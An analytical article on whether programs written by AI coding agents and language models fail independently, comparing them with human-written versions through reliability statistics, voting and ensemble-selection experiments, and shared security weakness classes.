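The problems come from a dataset described in *CodeNet* (2021) and had been public for years before most of these models existed, so some of the models have probably seen solutions to them. The team gives several reasons for doubting that memorisation explains the correlation. Failures were correlated across all the models, whichever company had trained them. The strongest models, which might be expected to remember most, had the least correlated failures. A memorised correct solution passes every test, so it doesn't enter the calculation of Z. The faults, such as slow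 algorithms and numbers too large for their variables, looked like the result of weak reasoning.

These arguments make it unlikely that memorised correct solutions produced the result, but they don't rule out memorised mistakes. The dataset contains about 13.9 million programs that people submitted to contest websites. Of these, 29.5% gave wrong answers, and others were too slow or used too much memory. Several models could have learned the same faulty approaches, such as slow algorithms, from these programs. The strongest models might show less correlation because they had learned more of the correct solutions.

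The team also argues that contest problems are a best case for independence because they are small, self-contained and clearly specified. If programs fail together on these problems, they are unlikely to fail independently in ordinary software, where requirements are ambiguous and change. Ambiguity does cause shared faults, as the early experiments with human programmers found. But larger programs leave their authors more choices than contest problems, which often have one obvious method. Avižienis and Lyu made a similar objection to the launch interceptor problem in the 1980s. Only experiments on larger programs can show which effect is stronger, and Campos lists more realistic problems among the next steps.

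## Human and machine versions compared on the same measures

The two launch interceptor experiments allow the closest comparison of human and machine programmers. Students in 1986 and coding agents in 2026 worked from the same specification, and each group's versions ran on a million random inputs. The agents used Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Composer models. By most measures, their versions were less diverse than the students'. The agents' versions failed together on fewer inputs, but far more of them failed at once on those inputs.

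Neither Knight and Leveson nor Ron and colleagues compare the groups in this way, so most of the table is newly calculated from their published counts. The steps are below.

| Measure | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Compared with the independence baseline | 9.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Most versions failing on one input | 8 of 27 | 18 of 48 |
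| Chance that two random versions both fail | 13 in a million | 57 in a million |
| Compared with the independence baseline | 36 times | 550 times |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a triple | 37 | 131 |
| Gain from voting | 19 times | 3 times |

### Twenty-one faulty versions in each group

The students' and agents' versions had almost the same number of failures. In each group, 21 versions failed at least once, and a single version caused more than half of the failures. The students' versions failed 18,962 times in total, an average of 903 per faulty version, and the agents' versions failed 18,597 times, an average of 886.

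The agents did better because more of their versions never failed (27 of 48, compared with 6 of the students' 27). The median student version failed 97 times and the median agent version not at all. Part of this advantage comes from leaving out the 21 attempts that didn't pass the acceptance test, which the agents had no chance to repair. But even with those attempts counted, 39% of the agents' programs (27 of 69) never failed, compared with 22% of the students'.

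In Shape of Code, Derek Jones suggests that the 1986 error rate was high because the programmers were students, since later experiments with people had much lower rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Hong Kong programmers of 2002 were also undergraduates, and 30 of their 34 versions never failed in 100,000 random tests.

### Counting inputs, pairs and triples

Knight and Leveson's test counts the inputs on which at least two versions fail. The students' versions had 1,255 such inputs, compared with about 127 expected if versions failed independently. The agents' versions had 429, compared with about 115 expected, so their failures were closer to independent.

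But the test ignores how many versions fail on each of those inputs. On an average coincident failure, three of the students' versions failed, compared with nearly eighteen of the agents'. Counting pairs of versions takes this into account. If k versions fail on an input, k(k − 1)/2 pairs fail together on it. For the students, the published counts for two to eight versions give

551×1 + 343×3 + 242×6 + 73×10 + 32×15 + 12×21 + 2×28 = 4,550.

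The 27 versions form 351 pairs, so two versions picked at random both fail on 4,550/351, or about 13, inputs in a million. For the agents, eighteen versions failed on the same 419 inputs and another two shared ten failures, which gives

419×153 + 10×1 = 64,117.

Dividing by the 1,128 pairs that 48 versions can form gives about 57 in a million.

The expected number of joint failures for a pair is the product of the two versions' failure counts divided by a million. Summed over all pairs, this comes to 127.7 for the students and 116.2 for the agents, so student pairs failed together 36 times as often as expected and agent pairs about 550 times as often. Flawless versions don't affect these ratios, because a pair that includes one adds nothing to the actual or expected total.

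The baselines for pairs are almost the same as those for inputs. If failures were independent, more than two versions would hardly ever fail at once, so nearly every coincident failure would involve just one pair. The actual averages were 3.6 pairs per coincident failure among the students' versions and 149 among the agents'. Multiplying the ratios for inputs by these averages gives the ratios for pairs, which are about 36 for the students (9.9 × 3.6) and about 550 for the agents (3.7 × 149). The two measures rank the groups in opposite orders because the agents' coincident failures involved so many more pairs.

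Triples follow the same pattern as pairs. If k of N versions fail on an input, the number of triples that lose the vote is

(N − k) × k(k − 1)/2 + k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6.

The first part counts triples in which exactly two versions fail, and the second counts triples in which all three fail. With 27 versions, an input on which two versions fail causes 25 triples to fail, and an input on which eight fail causes 588 to fail. The total over all inputs is 107,324 triple failures, an average of 36.7 for each of the 2,925 possible triples. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson give average failure rates of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for triples, which match 702 and 37 in a million after rounding.

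The difference is larger when five versions vote instead of three. The average group of five student versions would fail on 9.6 inputs in a million, about a quarter as many as the average group of three. For the agents' versions, the average would fall only from 131 to 111, because a few extra votes rarely change the outcome when more than a third of all versions share a fault. A vote among all 48 agents' versions would be right on every input, since the eighteen that share a fault are a minority. A vote among all 27 student versions would also be right on every input.

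In both groups, versions from different sources failed together somewhat less often than versions from the same source. Knight and Leveson list the coincident failures for each pair of one Virginia and one Irvine version. These total 1,773 over 162 pairs, an average of 11 per million inputs. The remaining pairs, from the same university, average 15 per million. For the agents, pairs from the same harness failed together on about 86 inputs per million and pairs from different harnesses on about 50. Much of that difference comes from the eleven flawless Codex versions, which appear in a larger share of the mixed pairs. Without them, the rates are roughly 115 and 90.

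### Checking the group of eighteen

The figures for pairs and groups of five agents depend on how the agents' failures overlapped. Ron and colleagues published only summaries of that overlap, but these are detailed enough to reconstruct it.

The average of 387.44 failures over 48 versions implies a total of 18,597. The worst version failed 10,469 times. Ron and colleagues also give the 99th percentile of the failure counts, 6,004, which with 48 values lies 53% of the way from the second-worst version to the worst. The second-worst therefore failed about 969 times. The 95th percentile, 429, similarly puts the third-worst at about 435 if the next one down failed 419 times. Subtracting the three worst leaves

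18,597 − 10,469 − 969 − 435 = 6,724 = 16×419 + 2×10.

This matches the published distribution, in which two versions failed 10 to 99 times, eighteen failed 100 to 1,000 times, and one failed more than 10,000 times.

The reported correlations help show which versions failed on the same inputs. Suppose the sixteen versions with 419 failures all failed on the same inputs, the two worst versions also failed on those inputs, and the two versions with ten failures shared all ten. The correlation φ should then be exactly 1 for 120 + 1 = 121 pairs, and zero or slightly negative for 56. Ron and colleagues' counts for pairs from the same harness and from different harnesses add up to exactly these numbers. Among the pairs written in different languages, the second-worst version should have a φ of about 0.66 with twelve others, and the worst should have a φ of between 0.1 and 0.2 with thirteen, which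 also matches the reported values.

The reconstruction also reproduces the results for triples. With 5,406 triples failing on 419 inputs each and another 46 failing on ten, the average is

(5,406×419 + 46×10)/17,296 = 130.99,

which is the published figure to the last digit.

The one discrepancy is in Jones's counts, which exceed Ron and colleagues' by seven inputs for Pascal and five each for Python and Rust. These differences would barely affect the comparison with the students. His baseline for Python, 57 instead of 24, is harder to explain, because it requires some Python versions to have failed more often than the published totals allow. Ron and colleagues have released their code and the agents' programs, so rerunning the programs could show which figures are correct.

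### How much depends on one mistake

The circle fault accounts for almost all of the agents' coincident failures. If every agent had used the right circle and nothing else had changed, pairs of versions would have failed together ten times in total, close to the baseline of 10.4. All ten would have come from a single pair, so the versions would still not have been truly independent. But a triple would have been thousands of times as reliable as a single version, and the agents' versions would have looked far more diverse than the students'.

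Knight and Leveson did not break down their coincident failures by fault, so the same calculation isn't possible for the students' programs. The students' coincident failures were also concentrated, though less so. Twelve pairs, each combining Virginia's version 3 or 8 with one of six Irvine versions, account for 81% of the coincident failures between the two universities' programs. These eight versions failed on overlapping but not identical sets of inputs.

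The two experiments also used different inputs. Knight and Leveson generated theirs to resemble what people at Boeing considered realistic use, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the range of possible values. The circle fault's failure rate depends on how often a flat triangle decides the result. If flat triangles had decided the result on a tenth as many inputs, two agent versions would have failed together on about 6 inputs in a million, less than half the students' rate. The different oracles probably matter less, since the ambiguity about angles can explain at most ten of the agents' coincident failures.

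Another difference is that 27 people wrote the students' versions, whereas one model could write up to three of the agents' versions. This has little effect on the result. The group's 18 versions must come from at least six models, so at most 18 of its 153 pairs can share a model. Excluding all of those pairs would still leave a joint failure rate of at least 51 in a million.

The results suggest that coding agents can be much less diverse than people on a problem where many of the agents share a misconception, but one program isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

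### People and models on three contest problems

Almeida and colleagues compared programs written by people and by language models on the same tests. The human-written programs came from an online programming contest site and predate the widespread use of language models, and the researchers kept only one per author in each programming language. The fourteen models ranged from small open-weight ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini. To compare programs of similar quality, they discarded the least reliable ones until the average failure rate fell to a chosen level. They then calculated R, the average failure rate of single programs divided by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail.

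These results can be converted to the measure used for the launch interceptor pairs. If single programs fail at an average rate p, both programs in a pair fail together at a rate of p/R. Independent failures would coincide at a rate of p², so the pair's rate is 1/(Rp) times the rate expected under independence.

| Problem | Average failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each |
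|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 59 times | 3 times | 1.6 times |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 470 times | 840 times | 250 times |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the ratio can't exceed 1/p and so has more room to grow when failures are rare. On 3n+1 the models' programs were much closer to independence than people's, but on Factovisors they were further from it. The Factovisors result rests on few faulty human programs. A faulty program fails at least one of the 5,000 tests, so an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means at most one program in twenty is faulty. Since 547 human programs were flawless, fewer than thirty faulty ones can remain. At an average rate of 1 in a million, the models' programs were closer to independence than people's, but at most two or three faulty human programs remain at that rate.

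For the third problem, Factors and Factorials, Almeida and colleagues report that people did better among the most reliable programs, with an R of 2,093 compared with 1,206 for the models. These numbers are almost certainly the sizes of the two pools. Adding two faulty programs to the 2,091 flawless human ones, and one to the 1,205 flawless model ones, gives exactly these totals. R equals the pool size, N, when no two different programs fail together but the same program can be drawn twice, because a faulty program is then paired with itself once in N draws. The figures for programs in C, 897 and 384, fit the same explanation. None of these figures is therefore evidence that people's programs were more diverse.

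Pairs of one human and one model program usually did best, and in some cases failed together less often than the baseline. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to people and models finding different tests hard. In the 3n+1 problem, a program receives two numbers, i and j, and must find the longest sequence that starts from any number between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 tests, compared with about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. The tests covered every combination of i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these, so many people presumably assumed that the smaller number would come first.

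This fault was at least as common among the human programs as the circle fault was among the agents' versions of the launch interceptor program. Discarding unreliable programs removes it from the ratios in the table. The open-weight models also did poorly on those 3,725 tests, so the mistake that the commercial models avoided is not unique to humans. Which group looks more diverse depends heavily on the traps in the particular problem.

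### Why the scores from 224 problems don't fit

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the experiment with twelve models and 224 contest problems. The experiment's similarity scores don't belong in the comparison with the students, mainly because each problem had so few tests. Two programs that fail the same one test out of ten fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, the highest ratio ten tests allow. For two launch interceptor programs that fail on the same 419 inputs in a million, the ratio is about 2,400.

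Nogueira and colleagues also chose the tests to expose mistakes, so the share of tests a program fails doesn't estimate how often it would fail in use. They had removed problems on which most programs were nearly perfect, a rule that would have excluded the launch interceptor problem. They used human programs only to supply the correct answers, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. Running the human submissions in the underlying dataset on the same tests would provide one.

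## Voting, selecting and running several models' programs together

Majority voting among programs written by language models has brought only modest gains. In the launch interceptor experiment of Ron and colleagues, votes of three programs averaged 131 failures in a million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. In the experiment of Nogueira and colleagues, votes of three and five programs achieved 0.43 and 0.44 of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A developer can also try the programs one after another until one passes a set of tests or, without tests, compare their outputs and treat any disagreement as a warning. One correct program among many may be enough for these methods, whereas a vote needs a majority.

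### Picking from a hundred candidates

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (October 2025), Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen tested how much a developer could gain by choosing among programs from ten models. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the CodeLlama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Anyone can download these models and run them on modest hardware, but their small size put them well behind the best models of the time.

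Two of the three benchmarks tested program repair. The models received a Java function with the faulty part marked and had to return a corrected version. Defects4J supplied 525 bugs from large open-source projects, and HumanEval-Java supplied 164 from short exercises. The third benchmark, LiveCodeBench, had 454 contest problems to solve in Python. Each model produced ten candidates per problem, for a total of 100 across all the models, and a problem counted as solved if at least one candidate passed its tests.

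The models often solved different problems. On Defects4J, the best single model repaired 112 bugs, but 205 were repaired by at least one of the ten models, 83% more. Even a weak model could contribute. The larger CodeLlama repaired only 47 bugs, but five of those were bugs that no other model of similar size could repair.

Diversity may not explain the whole increase. The ten models had a hundred attempts at each bug and the best model had only ten, so the best model might have repaired more bugs with another ninety. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, with ten tested candidates on each side, because developers are unlikely to look at more than ten proposed repairs and running a large project's tests takes a lot of computation. Under this limit, a developer using all ten models must choose which ten of the hundred candidates to test.

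### The popularity trap

Choosing the candidates that most resemble the others can give very poor results, even though several models that arrive at the same program may well be right. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found this when they scored each candidate by adding up its similarity to all the others, using CodeBLEU and a second measure of code similarity, and chose the highest scores. In what they called the "popularity trap", models often produce similar programs that are wrong, and these push out the correct ones.

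Suppose five programs, A to E, calculate the number of days in February, and a developer has time to test three of them. Any two of A, B and C have a similarity of 0.9. D has a similarity of 0.6 to each of those three, and E has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other four.

| Program | How it recognises a leap year | Days in February 1900 | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Every fourth year | 29 (wrong) | 2.6 each |
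| D | Every fourth year, but a century year only if 400 divides it | 28 (right) | 2.0 |
| E | Calls a date function that doesn't exist | None (crashes) | 0.8 |

The three most popular programs are A, B and C, so the developer tests the same mistake three times and never tries D. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues got better results by choosing varied programs. Their procedure starts with the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates, here A and E, then repeatedly adds the candidate that differs most from those already chosen. It picks D third because B and C are nearly copies of A.

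The table below gives the number of problems solved in the experiment when the candidates came from all ten models and CodeBLEU measured their similarity.

| Candidates tested for each problem | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from the best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| The ten most like the rest | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| The ten least like the rest | 109 | 129 | 107 |
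| One from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Ten chosen for variety | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| All hundred | 141 | 205 | 185 |

Choosing the least typical candidates avoids the trap but selects many programs that are unusual only because they are nonsense, like E. Choosing for variety worked better on all three benchmarks. On Defects4J it solved 164 problems, nearly 50% more than the best single model. On the other two benchmarks it solved only five more than the best model, and on LiveCodeBench it did worse than taking one candidate from each model.

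Variety's best result, more than 95% of the problems that any model solved, came from the five smaller models on HumanEval-Java. With all ten models, the figure was 90% on HumanEval-Java, 80% on Defects4J and 86% on LiveCodeBench. These percentages include the problems that the best model could solve by itself. Counting only the additional problems, variety achieved 56% of the possible gain on Defects4J, 26% on HumanEval-Java and 17% on LiveCodeBench.

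Majority voting would not necessarily do as badly as the popular candidates did. Only one of the ten candidates has to pass, so testing ten near-copies is wasteful even if the popular approach is usually right. A vote compares outputs on one input at a time, not the text of whole programs. In the February example, A, B and C agree with D on every year from 1901 to 2099, so a vote would give the right answer for those years, although none of the three would pass a test that included 1900.

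Selecting for variety also needs reliable tests, since nothing else distinguishes D from the other candidates. Passing them doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, as Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. Without tests, a developer has to rely on some form of agreement between programs. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2026) describes a method that selects a program by its similarity to other models' candidates in both text and behavior. This should help with programs like A and D, whose text is similar but whose outputs for 1900 differ, but it can't help if most of the programs are wrong in the same way.

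Two models may be enough to benefit from variety. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues split the ten tests evenly between two models, 17 of the 45 possible pairs repaired fewer Defects4J bugs than the better model alone, in one case fifteen fewer. When they chose for variety instead, every pair outperformed its better model on all three benchmarks.

### Problems that every model fails

No method of selection can find a correct program if none of the models has written one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines the co-failure rate, β, as the share of problems that every model gets wrong. A system that always returns one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by picking a model for each problem, can't have an accuracy above 1 − β.

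Pairwise comparisons, which most of the experiments so far use, don't determine this rate. Chen proves this for three or more models with essentially this example. Three models attempt four problems, and the table lists the models that fail on each.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Second case | A, B and C | A | B | C |

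In both cases, each model fails on half of the problems and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as they would if their failures were independent, so the correlation φ is zero for every pair. But β is 0% in the first case and 25% in the second.

Voting reverses the order of the two cases. In the first, two models fail on three of the four problems, so the majority is right on only one, while in the second it is right on three. A low β therefore means that at least one model is usually right, but the majority can still be wrong. This happened with the coding agents' versions of the launch interceptor program. No input made all 48 versions fail, so β was zero, but the majority of three randomly chosen versions still had a 31% chance of being wrong on each of the 419 inputs affected by the circle fault.

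Chen measured β for code with eighteen of the leading models of June 2026, compared with 67 models in the main study. The models wrote programs for 63 hard problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and a typical problem had about twenty tests. All eighteen models failed the same five problems, which gives a β of 7.9%. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few problems, and the 95% confidence interval is 2.6% to 17.6%.

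The best model solved 52 of the 63 problems, and the other models solved six that it did not. A system that always chose a correct program when there was one would therefore have solved 58. Chen did not train a system to choose among the models on these problems, so it is unknown how much of that gain a real system could achieve.

All eighteen models failed the same five problems, which is far more than independence would predict. The average model solved 45% of the problems, so if the failures had been independent, all eighteen would have failed together on fewer than 1 problem in 40,000. But the problems ranged from fairly hard to extremely hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts a large excess of shared failures from such differences alone. The models also didn't necessarily make the same mistake on a problem they all failed, since one program may have been too slow and another wrong.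 Chen ruled out faulty tests as an explanation by keeping only problems for which a known correct Python solution passed.

The share of problems that every model fails, β, depends heavily on the models and the problems. In the experiment by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, all ten models failed on 14% of the HumanEval-Java problems, 59% of the LiveCodeBench problems and 61% of the Defects4J bugs, even with ten attempts each. Adding a model can only lower β or leave it unchanged, and a single strong addition might solve many of the problems that the other models failed.

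### Disagreement as a warning

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output can be right, at least one program is wrong. A developer can notice this without knowing the right answer. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) used this observation in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* to define incoherence, the probability that two programs written by the same model for the same task disagree on a randomly chosen input.

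Incoherence sets a minimum for the error rate. Let E be the probability that one of the model's programs gives a wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is, and the probability of that is at most E + E. So

incoherence ≤ 2E.

For example, if two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's outputs must be wrong at least 5% of the time. The inequality sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of zero, however often it is wrong.

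Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with sixteen models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The tasks were short Python functions, 164 from the HumanEval benchmark and 426 from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs for each task, and the researchers compared those ten on 1,000 generated inputs. On average, disagreements among the ten revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks on which the model had made errors.

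Using more programs raised the detection rate, with diminishing returns. Two programs from GPT-4o detected 33% of the faulty HumanEval tasks and 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks. Ten programs detected about 70% on each benchmark, and fifty detected just over 80%. Sampling the programs with more randomness also raised the detection rate. Running the programs on more inputs made much less difference.

Agreement was only weak evidence that the programs were right. On MBPP, 30% of all outputs were wrong, compared with 19% on tasks where the comparison found no disagreement. The corresponding figures for HumanEval were 11% and 5%. Some of the undetected errors were presumably mistakes that a model repeated in every attempt at the task.

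Comparing programs from different models might expose mistakes that one model always makes, but not mistakes that the models share. The 48 launch interceptor versions form 1,128 pairs, and 693 of these include at least one version with the circle fault. In 540 of the 693, only one version has the fault, so a comparison could reveal it. In the other 153, both versions have it and will normally give the same wrong answer. Comparing two versions would catch the fault in 78% of the affected pairs, provided the inputs include a suitable triangle. The chance that 1,000 random inputs include one is only about a third.

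Valentin and colleagues write that their method never produces false positives, which is true as long as each input has only one right answer. An ambiguous specification may allow several right answers, as the launch interceptor specification did for some angles. Two correct programs may then disagree, but the disagreement is still useful because it exposes the ambiguity.

### When a model writes the tests

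Developers increasingly use a model to write a program's tests or review its code, as well as to write the program. A test consists of an input and an expected output, and a misconception can affect either. The model may leave flat triangles out of its test inputs. If it includes one but bases the expected output on the mistaken assumption that the relevant circle passes through all three points, a correct program will fail the test.

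Valentin and colleagues noted that a model's code might appear better when the same model had generated the test inputs, so they started from the inputs supplied with the benchmarks. They did not measure this effect. Nogueira and colleagues used a model to generate test inputs but took the expected outputs from human-written solutions. This protects against wrong expected outputs, but the model may still omit inputs that the tests need.

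The launch interceptor experiment offers indirect evidence that it is not enough for coding agents to test their own programs. The agents could run their programs and write tests, yet 18 of the 48 accepted versions contained the circle fault. Ron and colleagues did not report which tests the agents wrote, so some may have tested little, and others may have tested a flat triangle but expected the wrong answer.

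As in the early experiments with human programmers, even good tests can make the remaining faults more alike. Suppose a hundred programs contain 80 individual slips and 20 instances of a misconception that the test writer shares. If the tests catch 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misconceptions, 8 slips and 18 misconceptions remain. There are far fewer faults, but the misconception's share of those faults has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds. Comparing the programs or taking a vote is then less useful than before testing.

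Researchers could measure the problem directly by having several models write tests for their own and one another's faulty programs, then checking whether each model's tests miss more of its own faults than of the others'. The same design would work for reviews.

### Galápagos and compiler errors

Some systems run several variants of a program at once to protect against a different kind of fault. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to guard against mistakes made by compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and three of its authors later ran the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents.

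A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one without warning. For example, one short C program should print −3 but prints −1 when compiled with one version of Clang. Running the same compiled program twice would not help. A differently written program that does the same thing may avoid the bug, because compiler bugs often depend on small details of the source code.

Galápagos starts from an existing C function, called the reference. It sends the reference to GPT-4o and asks for several "different but equivalent" implementations in either C or Go. Each variant must compile by itself and as part of the original project, then pass the project's tests. Finally, a checking tool must prove that the variant returns the same result as the reference for every possible input. The tool compares them in an intermediate form, which the compiler produces before optimising the code and translating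 it into machine instructions.

In the third stage, Galápagos replaces the reference with a wrapper that runs the original function and all the accepted variants. The program continues with the returned value if they all agree and stops otherwise. Galápagos doesn't take a majority vote, so it prevents a wrong result from spreading but can't supply the right one.

Ron, Gaspar and colleagues tried the tool on 30 short functions from six open-source projects, including the cryptography library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. GPT-4o wrote 600 variants, of which 455 passed the projects' tests but only 170 passed the proof of equivalence. Some of the other 285 may have been correct, because the checking tool could not handle every instruction. Others were definitely wrong. For one variant that had passed its tests, the tool found a pair of inputs for which the reference returned about 13.4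 trillion and the variant about 7.2 billion.

To test the protection, the team took three unresolved Clang bugs and had Galápagos make variants of a small function that triggered each one. Each time, the compiler bug affected only the original function, so the results disagreed and the program stopped instead of returning a wrong value. This shows the method can work, but three bugs are too few to estimate how often it would. A function with one added variant took about twice as long to run. The method applies only to functions that always return the same result for the same input and have no side effects.

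Galápagos can't show whether models make independent mistakes when they work from a specification, because GPT-4o only rewrites existing code, and that reference code defines what counts as correct. If the reference uses the wrong circle for three radar points, a variant that used the right one would fail the equivalence proof, so every accepted variant shares the mistake by design. The variants can differ only in faults that enter after the proof, such as those introduced by the compiler.

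### Five programs from one specification

Zheng, Okamura and Dohi (2025) presented *Can Generative AI Enhance the Effectiveness of N-Version Programming?* at a symposium on software faults in Shanghai in November 2025. A much larger project the following spring used several versions more loosely. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes building five versions of a drawing application in the style of Adobe Illustrator, working alone in the evenings for 120 to 160 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did most of the coding. Four versions, in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, have nearly the same features, and a fifth, simpler one runs in a web browser.

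All five programs follow one specification of about 23,000 lines, which lists the application's panels, tools, menus and much of their behaviour. Each program reads this document when it starts and builds its screens from it. The programs also share the design of the component that interprets the document. That component was first written in Python, and Hickey reused it or had it translated for the other versions. He compared the versions by carrying out the same actions in each and looking for differences, but did not run them together or take votes.

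Hickey found that the most informative differences revealed gaps in the specification rather than ordinary bugs. One gap concerned mixing colours from cyan, magenta, yellow and black. At 100% black, the result is black whatever the other three values are, so three of the four full versions reset those values to zero. A user who moved the black slider to 100% and back down therefore lost the original colour. The fourth version kept the values, as Hickey wanted, and he changed the specification to require this.

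A majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour in this case, because most versions followed the bad reading of the specification. In another case, only the Python version was wrong. It discarded a colour code that the user had typed, and a vote would have corrected it. Comparing the versions exposed both problems because at least one version differed from the rest each time.

The colour problem also shows that a model's review can miss a gap that the model later fills badly. Before writing each part of the specification, Hickey had Claude check the design for inconsistencies and missing details, but several gaps remained. He reports that when a specification allowed more than one reading, Claude confidently chose one without mentioning the others. This is one developer's experience, not a measurement, but it suggests that asking the same model to check a specification is a poor substitute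 for comparing programs.

From this experience, Hickey judges that a second version reveals most gaps, a third reveals some subtler ones, and further versions add little, though he did not count the gaps each version revealed. He also accepts that his versions are less independent than those of human teams, because they share a specification and come from models with the same training. Changes usually passed from one version to the next in a fixed order, so the later versions did not develop in isolation. However, each version had to use a different programming language and screen-drawing system, which forced some variety.

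The specification is the common point of failure. If it had required the colour values to be reset, all five programs would have reset them and the comparison would have found no differences. Derek Jones made this point on a system safety mailing list, writing that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. Thomas replied that Hickey had not claimed high reliability or presented the project as N-version programming in its original sense.

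Hickey's project had about 4,600 automated tests but no separate set of correct answers for the whole application, so nobody knows how many mistakes all five versions still share.

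## The same security weaknesses in code from different models

Most of the experiments so far judged programs by their outputs. This works badly for security, because a program with a serious weakness can pass every ordinary test. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a C program that adds two numbers typed by the user. The program gives the right answer for almost any sum a tester would think of trying. But C usually stores a whole number in 32 bits, which leaves no room for anything above 2,147,483,647. If a user adds 1 to that number, the program prints −2,147,483,648, which is the kind of failure an attacker will look for.

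Shared weaknesses also matter when nobody runs the versions together. Suppose a thousand firms each ask an AI assistant for a script that downloads prices from a website. An attacker has to study the scripts separately if they contain different mistakes, but if the assistants all leave out the same check, one method of attack works on most of the scripts, and a firm is no safer for having picked a different assistant than other firms did.

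### A shared class is not a shared flaw

Security researchers group weaknesses into vulnerability classes. In SQL injection, for example, a program inserts a user's text into a database command, which lets the user add their own commands. A flaw is a single instance of a weakness at a specific place in a program. If one program has SQL injection in its login form and another has it in its search box, the two flaws belong to the same class, but an attack on the first program's login form won't work on the second program.

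Two programs that do the same job can share a class of weakness without being open to all the same attacks. Server-side request forgery (SSRF), for example, means getting a program to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly, such as a page on a company's internal network. Suppose one web scraper refuses the address "localhost", which stands for the computer it runs on, but accepts its numeric equivalent, 127.0.0.1. Another scraper checks nothing. An attacker who enters "localhost" gets past only the second scraper, but one who enters 127.0.0.1 gets past both. As with coincident failures, the test is whether one input defeats both programs, but most studies of AI-generated code count classes of weakness.

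### Nine scripts from three assistants

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (July 2026), Kahn and Hastings studied the kind of script an office worker might request and use without review. They gave the same three prompts to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Each assistant had one attempt at each prompt, which produced nine Python scripts. All nine did what the prompts asked.

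Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed each script for "common security vulnerabilities" and listed up to five in each. It merged its 45 findings into 17 classes. Nine classes appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two. Kahn and Hastings concluded that the risk depends on the task, not the assistant.

Some classes appeared in all three scripts for the same task.

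| Task | Classes found | Examples found in all three scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Collect product data from a website | 9 | SSRF |
| Send emails from a template | 7 | Template injection; overly broad error handling |
| Sort new files into folders | 7 | Path traversal through the settings file; symlink attack |

In this study, template injection means that text in the recipient list can alter the message. Path traversal means that someone who edits the settings file can make the script write files almost anywhere on the computer. In a symlink attack, someone places a link to another file in the folder the script watches, and the script treats the link as an ordinary file.

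### How much overlap chance would produce

Kahn and Hastings did not compare the overlap with what chance would produce, but their counts allow a new calculation. ChatGPT's code contained 13 of the 17 classes, Copilot's 14 and Gemini's 12. If the classes had fallen at random, the expected number in all three would be

17 × (13/17) × (14/17) × (12/17) = 7.6,

and the expected number in at least two would be 14.7. The actual numbers were nine and 14. Chance alone would put nine or more classes in all three assistants' code about 18% of the time.

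A large overlap was unavoidable because each assistant's code contained most of the classes. ChatGPT's code lacked four, Copilot's three and Gemini's five. Even if no two assistants had lacked the same class, five classes would still have appeared in code from all three. The totals therefore show that the weaknesses were common, but they show very little about whether the assistants tend to have the same ones.

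The published counts also don't quite add up. The three assistants' totals sum to 39, but nine classes found in all three, five in exactly two and three in only one give 27 + 10 + 3 = 40. If one assistant's total is one too low, the number of classes expected in all three rises to just over eight, even closer to the actual nine.

The limit of five findings also distorts the comparison between assistants. The nine scripts produced 45 findings, so the reviewer must have reached the limit on every script. Each assistant had exactly fifteen findings before merging, however secure its code was. Kahn and Hastings take the similar totals, and severity scores that differ by less than 10%, as signs that no assistant wrote safer code than the others, but the limit would have pushed these figures together even if one had.

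### The same weakness in the same task

The repetition within tasks is stronger evidence. The reviewer listed five findings for each of a task's three scripts, fifteen in all. If the scripts had nothing in common, these findings could have fallen into fifteen different classes, but they fell into only nine for the scraper and seven for each of the other two tasks. If each script had five classes picked at random from the 17, the three scripts would have about eleven different classes between them. Some of the repetition comes from the tasks themselves, since a script that only sorts files can't have a weakness in its email headers.

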